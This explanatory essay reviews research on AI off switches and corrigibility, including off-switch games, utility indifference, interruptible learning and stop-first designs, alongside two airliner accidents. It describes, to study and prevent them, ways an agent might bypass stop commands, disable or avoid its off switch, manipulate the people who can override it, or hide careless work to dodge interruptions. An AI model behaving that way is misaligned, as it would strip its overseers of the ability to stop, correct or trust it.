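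An agent that maximises the operator's payoff could take all this into account, so it doesn't strictly need the harms to be equal. But it would then need a sound estimate of how bad the worst outcomes are, which makes the third premise even harder to satisfy. Stopping can also do more harm than continuing. In the off-switch game, being switched off is harmless, but switching off an aircraft's engines in flight or stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is not.

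Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the most persuasive case for ignoring an operator. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. This is surely right, but the toddler's parents and the car's designers can make that decision before the journey. That is quite different from giving an adult a switch and letting the car decide, after each press, whether the adult was being sensible. The toddler example supports choosing operators carefully, but gives much less support to an agent that chooses which of its operator's stop commands to obey.

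### When the operator and the agent know different things

Even an operator who never makes a mistake may not get an agent to defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the operator knows everything relevant. In their main example, an agent has some computer code that should delete files for its operator. The operator knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

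| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before it runs the code. An operator with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and should refuse, while one with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and should agree. The overall average is 1.

The agent can do better by running older code at once and asking only about newer code. Running older code yields 1 on average. When the agent asks about newer code, an operator with version 2.0 agrees and gets 5, and one with version 1.0 refuses and gets 0, for an average of 2.5. The plan's overall average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well, so an agent that maximizes the result for a perfectly rational operator will sometimes bypass the off switch.

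The agent's reason has nothing to do with startle or carelessness. An operator with version 1.0 who refuses older code is making a sensible decision, because they can't see that the code would have worked. The business-jet crew who didn't know that the Cessna was descending were in a similar position.

In this example, sharing information would remove the reason to bypass the operator. If the agent could tell the operator which type of code it had, the operator could approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. But the operator could also tell the agent which version they had, and the agent could then decide alone and get the same average. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the agent can always defer without loss if the operator knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and that the agent never needs to defer if it knows everything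 relevant that the operator knows.

Between these extremes, giving the operator more information can improve the average payoff while making the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, the operator has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If they can see only the first digit, the agent does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of 1. If they can see the whole number, the agent does best by running one type of code without asking and asking only about the other. This gives about 1.33, compared with about 1.17 if it always asked.

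Part of the explanation is that the operator can infer something from being asked. If the agent asks only about newer code, an operator who receives a question knows that the code is newer. However, Garber and colleagues show that giving the operator more information can reduce deference even when the operator draws no conclusion from being asked, and that letting the agent send a few more messages can also reduce it.

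All these results assume that asking carries no penalty, that the AI and the operator interact only once, and that the operator is rational. Garber and colleagues prove by example that more information or communication can reduce deference, but they don't know how often this happens in practice.

### What depends on the agent's goal

In all the games above, the agent tries only to get the best result for the operator. This assumption gives an uncertain agent a reason to wait for a rational operator. An agent paid per booking would have no such reason, since stopping would lose it the booking. The assumption also leads the agent to ignore an operator who errs too often. An agent built to stop when told, whatever it expected to gain by continuing, would stop without comparing 8 − 10*e* with 6.

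Some of the arithmetic holds whatever the agent wants. If the operator errs 30% of the time and the agent's other figures are right, a stopped action has a 37% chance of being bad. An agent that always obeys can accept this figure and use it to decide what to learn from the stop. Obeying also gives this operator 5 on average, when they could have had 6. People who want an obedient agent should admit that obedience sometimes makes the operator worse off.

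Even that loss depends on what we include in the payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what a person cares about. Many people would mind being overruled by a machine, even when the machine was right. With an error rate of 0.3, continuing after a stop gains 2.6 on average, so if the operator's dislike of being overruled outweighs that gain, an agent serving them properly would stop. But the agent would have to estimate how much the operator minds, and it could get that wrong too.

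The agent may also have sources of information other than the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable its off switch, gather the information it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that would each defer when alone may not defer as a group if their actions interfere with or reinforce each other. If the value of two actions together is just the sum of their separate values, the group defers whenever each agent would. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found two-agent cases in which one agent sought supervision more as the operator became less rational, the opposite of what happens in the simpler game.

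Giving the agent some other goal doesn't solve the problem by itself. Thornley proves in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that agents meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to stop someone pressing the shutdown button, or try to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead ask what an agent must do, whatever its goal, for its operator to be safe. They require three things. First, the agent must shut down whenever the operator asks. Second, the operator must ask whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse on average than shutting it down, and the agent must not undermine this by deceiving or threatening them. Third, shutting the agent down must not leave the operator worse off than some neutral level, so that the agent can't make itself too valuable to stop. If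 all three hold, the operator can expect to end up no worse off than that neutral level.

This guarantee holds even if the operator stops the agent too often, though a startled operator who presses the button for no good reason loses some of the benefit. The guarantee can fail if an inattentive operator doesn't press the button when they should. If the agent only maximises the operator's payoff, needless stops, rather than missed ones, can make acting without permission look better than waiting. Missed stops are the greater worry for an operator who mainly wants to be safe.

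## Stopping first and interpreting afterwards

An agent can obey a stop command without first working out whether stopping is a good idea. Under one proposal, it stops as soon as an authorised operator tells it to, whether the operator disapproves of its work, has misread a gauge, was startled or pressed the wrong key by accident. The agent or its designers consider the reason later, when they decide whether it should behave differently next time.

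To stop, the agent only has to know that the command came from someone entitled to give it, but to change its habits, it needs good grounds for thinking that the operator disapproved. If a driver brakes for a shadow, the car should slow down immediately, but it shouldn't start slowing down at the same spot every morning.

### Why the reason should wait

Operators most need to be able to stop an agent when it has gone wrong, but the fault that led it astray may also distort how it interprets the stop. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a corrupted list of suppliers and is sending money to the wrong account. The operator presses stop. The payment is correct according to the agent's list, so the agent concludes that the operator probably pressed stop by mistake. The corrupted list has caused both the wrong payment and the wrong explanation, and an agent that acted on that explanation would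 send the money.

Letting an agent ignore stops it judges to be accidental would also reward it for judging them that way. If the agent has this permission during training and is scored on finished tasks, every stop it classes as an accident gives it another chance to finish, whatever the real reason for the stop. Training would then tend to make it class more stops as accidents, though nobody intended this.

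If the agent has to stop either way, most of that reward disappears. A smaller incentive remains, because an agent that labels its own stops can keep its habits by calling the stops accidental. Someone else should therefore label the stops, or at least check a sample of the agent's labels.

This policy causes many needless stops, but asking the operator to reconsider can recover much of the loss. In the earlier example, the agent's proposals were worth +10 four times in five and −10 otherwise. An operator who erred 30% of the time got 5 on average from an agent that obeyed, and 6 from one that acted without asking. After stopping, the obedient agent could show the operator what it was doing and ask whether to resume.

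Out of 100 proposals, this operator stops 24 good ones and 14 bad ones. If they err only 10% of the time on the second look, they restart about 22 of the good ones and one or two of the bad ones. The average rises from 5 to about 7, which is better than the agent could do by ignoring them. This result assumes that the delay does no harm and that the second look is a fresh judgement. That seems reasonable for an operator who was startled, but less so for one with a lasting misunderstanding.

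### Two aircraft that trimmed against their pilots

In two airline accidents, an automatic system kept working against the pilots' corrections. Both accidents involved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its angle determines whether the aircraft tends to pitch up or down, and pilots call adjusting it trimming. For short-term changes, they push or pull the control column to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser.

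Lion Air 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS was supposed to trim the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It used a single sensor, which was reading about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists what followed second by second. Before the captain handed over control, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and the pilots trimmed it back up each time.

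The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. According to KNKT, this design assumed that pilots would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. If the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, even after the twenty-first correction. On other 737s, pulling back on the column also stops nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling back.

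After the handover, the first officer made shorter corrections. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, the automatic trim ran nose-down for 23 seconds before a final burst, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for ten seconds. The pull on the column eventually exceeded 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a fault within three seconds and trim away any force on the column, and it never tested repeated activations of MCAS. These assumptions failed when a faulty sensor set off MCAS. The same sensor also produced a continuous stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, which made it harder for the crew to recognise the problem and respond as Boeing expected.

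The other accident happened at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach by hand and accidentally triggered a lever that selects go-around mode. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the crew then engaged the autopilots with that mode still on. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to continue the landing.

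The push moved the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and trimmed the nose up to make the aircraft climb. The stabiliser reached its nose-up limit 19 seconds after the autopilot came on. The crew switched the autopilot off 12 seconds later, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When the captain decided to go around after all, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed.

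Each design gave the pilots' inputs a meaning, though neither system interpreted them as a person would. MCAS treated a press of the trim switch as a correction that had solved the problem. The Nagoya autopilot treated the deliberate push as a disturbance to its planned path and worked to cancel it, yet it gave full effect to the lever, which nobody had meant to trigger.

Before the Nagoya accident, Airbus had offered airlines an autopilot modification in response to three incidents in which pilots and automatic systems had worked against each other. In go-around mode above 400 feet, the modified autopilot would disconnect if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel, whatever the pilot's reason for pushing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim. Airbus had recommended it but had not made it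 mandatory, and China Airlines planned to install it when the computers next needed repair.

These accidents are evidence against giving an override only a brief or partial effect. They don't show what happens when an agent reasons that it shouldn't obey, because neither system modeled the pilots' reasons. They also don't show that every correction should count as a full stop. Pilots trim constantly in normal flight, and a protective system that shut down permanently the first time they did would rarely be available. Designers have to decide which inputs are adjustments and which are stops, and make sure the operator knows the difference.

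The 737 did have a proper stop. Two switches beside the throttles cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, so neither MCAS nor anything else could drive it. The evening before the accident, another crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft. They used these switches, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The crew had stopped the machine in time, but nobody followed up properly. The captain reported the conflicting instruments and a warning light, but not the stall warning, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches, and someone returned the switches to normal after landing. The people who could have acted on the stop therefore never learned what the crew had done. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the reported faults and released the aircraft for its last flight. A full report might not have led the engineer to the misaligned sensor, but KNKT considers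 such information critical for keeping an aircraft airworthy.

### Building in a stop

The cutout switches work regardless of what MCAS calculates. An AI agent could similarly have a small module that shuts it down on command, regardless of the agent's estimate of what is worth doing. Carey argues that designers could then rely on this one module, which they have checked, without needing every part of the agent's beliefs and values to be right.

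In the earlier example, a programmer's sign error gives the agent a 10% chance of overvaluing a risky action. With a hard-coded stop, the operator can start by ordering the agent to take the safe action. A sound agent obeys, which is worth 1. A faulty agent tries to take the risky action anyway, and the operator shuts it down, which is worth 0. The average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only if the faulty agent passes through a point at which the stop can reach it. Carey goes through several variants of the example:

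| What the designers build | Can the agent avoid the stop? | Best average for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey a stop | No | Below 0 |
| A hard-coded stop | No | At least 0.9 |
| A hard-coded stop | Yes | Below 0 |
| A hard-coded stop, with a large reward for shutting down | Yes | 0 |
| A hard-coded stop, with compensation for shutting down | Yes, at a slight cost | Above 0 |
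| A hard-coded stop, with compensation for shutting down | Yes, at a slight gain | Below 0 |

In the third row, the faulty agent knows that operators sometimes give the wrong order and takes a route on which nobody can stop it. A large reward for shutting down removes its reason to do this, but then even a sound agent shuts itself down and does no work.

The last two rows use utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that Nate Soares and colleagues examined in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. The designers give the agent a reward for being shut down that exactly equals what it would have expected to gain by continuing. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, being stopped halfway is also worth 10, so it gains nothing by resisting the operator.

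An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button either, so a trivial benefit can be enough to make it avoid the stop. In Carey's final variant, the agent can gain slightly by doing so, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else. Telling the agent to obey whenever it is indifferent doesn't help much, because perfect compensation makes it indifferent at every point where a stop is possible. It would then always follow the operator's orders, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

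Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's objectives instead. Deferring to the operator comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. The objectives are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. For example, if the task can earn at most 100 points and disobeying a stop loses 1,000, an agent that knows it has received a stop will always score higher by obeying.

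Ranking works less well when the agent isn't sure it has received a stop. With the same numbers, an agent that thinks there is a 5% chance that an ambiguous message is a stop expects to lose 50 points by carrying on, and it may gain 100. Larger weights reduce the problem but make the agent halt for messages that are less and less likely to be stops. Nayebi proves limits on how often an agent will break the rules, but they depend on the agent having learned each objective with only small errors. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible.

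### When the agent decides whether to be supervised

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, start from the fact that an operator can't watch every step. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the operator simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The operator can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the operator oversees, so even an operator who chooses to oversee can't stop an agent that acts alone.

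Overman and Bayati study nearly the opposite of a hard-coded stop. They deliberately exclude forced overrides to examine what would make an agent submit to oversight voluntarily. They prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the operator. These conditions tie both players' rewards to a shared quantity, so that an agent raising its own reward also raises that quantity, and they make asking burdensome for the agent. Designers have to set up the rewards so that these conditions hold.

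In a simple simulation, an agent learned a short route to its goal, and then the researchers put lava across it. The simulated operator didn't know where the agent was going and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent still learned to ask the operator near the lava, the operator learned to oversee it there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. The main test used realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and the method reduced safety violations. A language model played the operator in that test, so the results don't show how well a tired or distracted person would do.

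Learning when to ask could usefully supplement a stop that always works, because it directs the operator's attention to the risky moments, but it is a poor substitute for one. If an agent asks before 95% of dangerous actions and the operator oversees 90% of those, about one dangerous action in seven still goes unchecked. The agent is also least likely to ask about dangers it has failed to recognise.

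*The Veto Variable* analyses the incentive some agents would have to avoid asking, but does not propose a design. Let *v* be the chance that people override the agent and *L* the average loss to its goal when they do. The possibility of an override then reduces what the agent expects to achieve by *vL*. With a 10% chance of an override and a loss of 40, the reduction is 4, so the agent would give up anything less than 4 to rule out overrides.

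The argument applies only if the agent thinks overrides have no corrective value. If an average override disrupts work worth 40 but prevents a mistake that would lose 60, the agent gains 20 and should want to keep the operator involved. *The Veto Variable* points out that this can be true even for an agent that is certain about its goal, as long as it expects people to catch errors in how it pursues that goal. Whether real systems think of overrides as pure interference is an open question.

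An agent could also obey every stop but make sure that stops rarely come. *The Veto Variable* describes agents that make themselves indispensable or influence the people who could override them. Such an agent might even want people to flourish while their power to stop it became a formality. A rule about obeying stops therefore needs a second rule against manipulating the people who give them.

### When the stop is dangerous

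An AI agent can face a smaller version of the problem pilots face late in a take-off, when braking can be worse than continuing. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts to a new database, and halting at once would leave some accounts in neither place. Even if the agent is meant to obey the stop first, someone still has to decide what stopping involves.

The designers can decide in advance how the agent should stop. For the database, stopping might mean starting nothing new, finishing or undoing the current account within ten seconds, and then halting. For a car on a motorway, it might mean slowing down and pulling onto the hard shoulder. The operator should know the procedure beforehand, and a second press should halt the agent immediately. If the agent could decide for itself how long it needed to stop safely, it would again be free to find reasons to continue.

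A stop may also reveal a problem that the machine was masking. When the Nagoya crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was left trimmed to climb steeply. The A300 had once sounded a warning when the stabiliser moved in automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound from all automatic flight. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought a continuous warning would have alerted the crew to the change. An agent that stops should likewise report what it has left unfinished or unstable, because the operator may have only seconds to deal with it.

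No procedure makes every stop safe. An agent controlling a chemical reaction may reach a point where stopping is as dangerous as continuing. The designers may then have to disable or delay the stop for a short, fixed period that the operator knows about. Unlike letting the agent judge each stop as it comes, this lets people choose the exception beforehand and check whether it was reasonable.

### When operators disagree

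If one operator says stop and another says continue, the simplest cautious rule is to let anyone with authority stop the agent but require agreement to restart it. On the Claymore platform, such a rule would have let the superintendent halt production at the first request, about half an hour before the manager agreed.

The effect of stopping first depends on how many people have a stop button. Suppose each operator independently has a 60% chance of noticing a real danger and a 2% chance of stopping the agent needlessly during a shift. One operator misses 40% of dangers. Five operators together miss about 1%, but the chance of a needless stop rises from 2% to nearly 10%.

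These figures assume the operators make mistakes independently. Five people looking at the same faulty display may all miss the same danger, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The rule also makes it easy for one person to obstruct everyone else. If delay would be very harmful, as when the agent runs a hospital's emergency dispatch, the organisation might let only a few people stop it, or have a human dispatcher take over when someone does. The agent shouldn't choose which operator to obey, because it could then side with whichever one wanted it to continue.

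### When to resume

MCAS resumed by itself after five seconds, with no evidence that the fault had gone. The previous evening's crew also tested resuming, but with a stop ready that they knew would work. While working through a checklist, the captain restored power to the stabiliser. When the nose dropped again, the crew learned that the fault was still there, and the captain cut the power for the rest of the flight.

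An agent should therefore stay stopped until an operator restarts it. It can explain what it was doing, correct a factual error and ask to continue. A worker who stopped a machine because a pallet fell over needs only a moment to look round and restart it. If the agent restarted itself whenever it concluded that the operator had been startled, it would again be acting on its own interpretation of the operator, after only a short delay.

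Repeated requests can also wear an operator down, as seems to happen when users approve nearly every command. An agent that asks to resume every thirty seconds may get permission without convincing the operator. The agent would do better to ask once, give its reasons, and ask again only when it has new information.

An operator may want to let an agent resume by itself when little is at stake. Someone who often pauses a music recommender by accident could set it to restart after a minute. The operator chose this in advance and can reverse it, so the agent still isn't judging whether a particular stop was intended.

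### Learning from stops without learning to avoid them

Interruptions can distort what an agent learns even if it always obeys them. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying a box in from the yard and 6 for sorting one indoors. Its operator interrupts half the trips to the yard because of rain, and an interrupted trip gets no reward. The average reward for a trip to the yard is then 5, so a robot that learns from its rewards will stay indoors even when it isn't raining.

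Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with this problem. The goal is for an agent to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, and the paper shows that some standard learning methods already do this under suitable conditions. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so it can learn that a trip to the yard is worth 10 even though the operator forced the robot to turn back. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually follows, even if that action was forced, so it needs a modification.

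This removes one reason for the agent to avoid being interrupted, but the agent also learns nothing from the interruption. If the operator stops the robot in the yard because it is crushing the boxes, the robot will still value those trips as highly as before. It has to learn of the operator's objection another way, such as from a later report that crushed boxes are worth nothing. That fits the proposal to interpret stops afterwards, but someone has to write the report.

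Designers could instead count each interruption as a penalty, as the RLIF method does, but an agent can reduce its interruptions in more than one way. Suppose an operator stops a programming agent in 10% of tasks, and that this figure would fall to 4% if the agent checked its changes more carefully, but to 1% if it hid the same careless changes in long, tedious output. A penalty for each interruption would then favour hiding the changes.

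The landing craft that learned to fly too slowly is a milder case of the problem, since it became overcautious but didn't hide anything. How often agents would learn to hide things depends on whether they get a chance to discover this during training and on how closely the operator looks.

To test whether an agent has only become harder to catch, designers can have people inspect a random sample of its work, including tasks that nobody interrupted. The answer is yes if interruptions have fallen but the inspectors find as many careless changes as before. Designers can also base the agent's reward on what the inspectors find, so that it gains nothing by going unnoticed. Inspection takes much more work than counting button presses, but it measures the behaviour that people care about.

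### How agents handle changes in mid-task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether web agents could adapt when a user changed a request partway through. They took 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and rewrote each one so that the user first gave an incomplete, mistaken or overly detailed request. The missing information arrived after the agent had taken about 60% of the actions it used when nobody interrupted it. This table shows how often six models met the user's final request when the update added a requirement:

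| Model | Without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

All the models used the update, and most of the improvement came within ten actions of receiving it. Updates rarely spoiled a task that the agent would otherwise have completed (one to five cases per model). The remaining failures don't show that the agents ignored their users, because some tasks were probably too hard for them anyway. These models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

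When agents failed both with and without the update, all six models wrote more text on average before failing, and five also took more actions. An operator who sees an agent struggling with a new instruction may therefore do better to stop it than to send another correction.

The benchmark doesn't test whether agents obey a command to stop. Zou and colleagues studied additions, revisions and retractions. A retraction withdrew a detail of the request, not the whole task. An agent could do very well at all three and still finish one more purchase after its user told it to stop. A test of stopping would count the actions an agent takes after the command, and would include stop commands that looked like mistakes.

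### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly but should not resist through lying, sabotage or attempts to escape. If a request to pause or stop really comes from Anthropic, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, partly because stopping is rarely harmful. If the people it answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

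OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec forbids the model from adopting goals of its own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. It also says that an agent working independently should have an agreed scope, including a point at which it stops unless a person extends it. The agent then stops even if the operator has forgotten about it, so safety depends less on someone noticing a problem in time.

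Both sets of rules come close to requiring models to stop first and interpret afterwards, and Anthropic's rules explicitly separate obeying from agreeing. But the rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not always behave that way. Anthropic's reason for obeying is also weakest for work like the database transfer, where stopping halfway can do damage. A company that uses an agent for such work still has to decide what a safe stop looks like and who can order one, then press the button in a trial run to see whether the agent stops.
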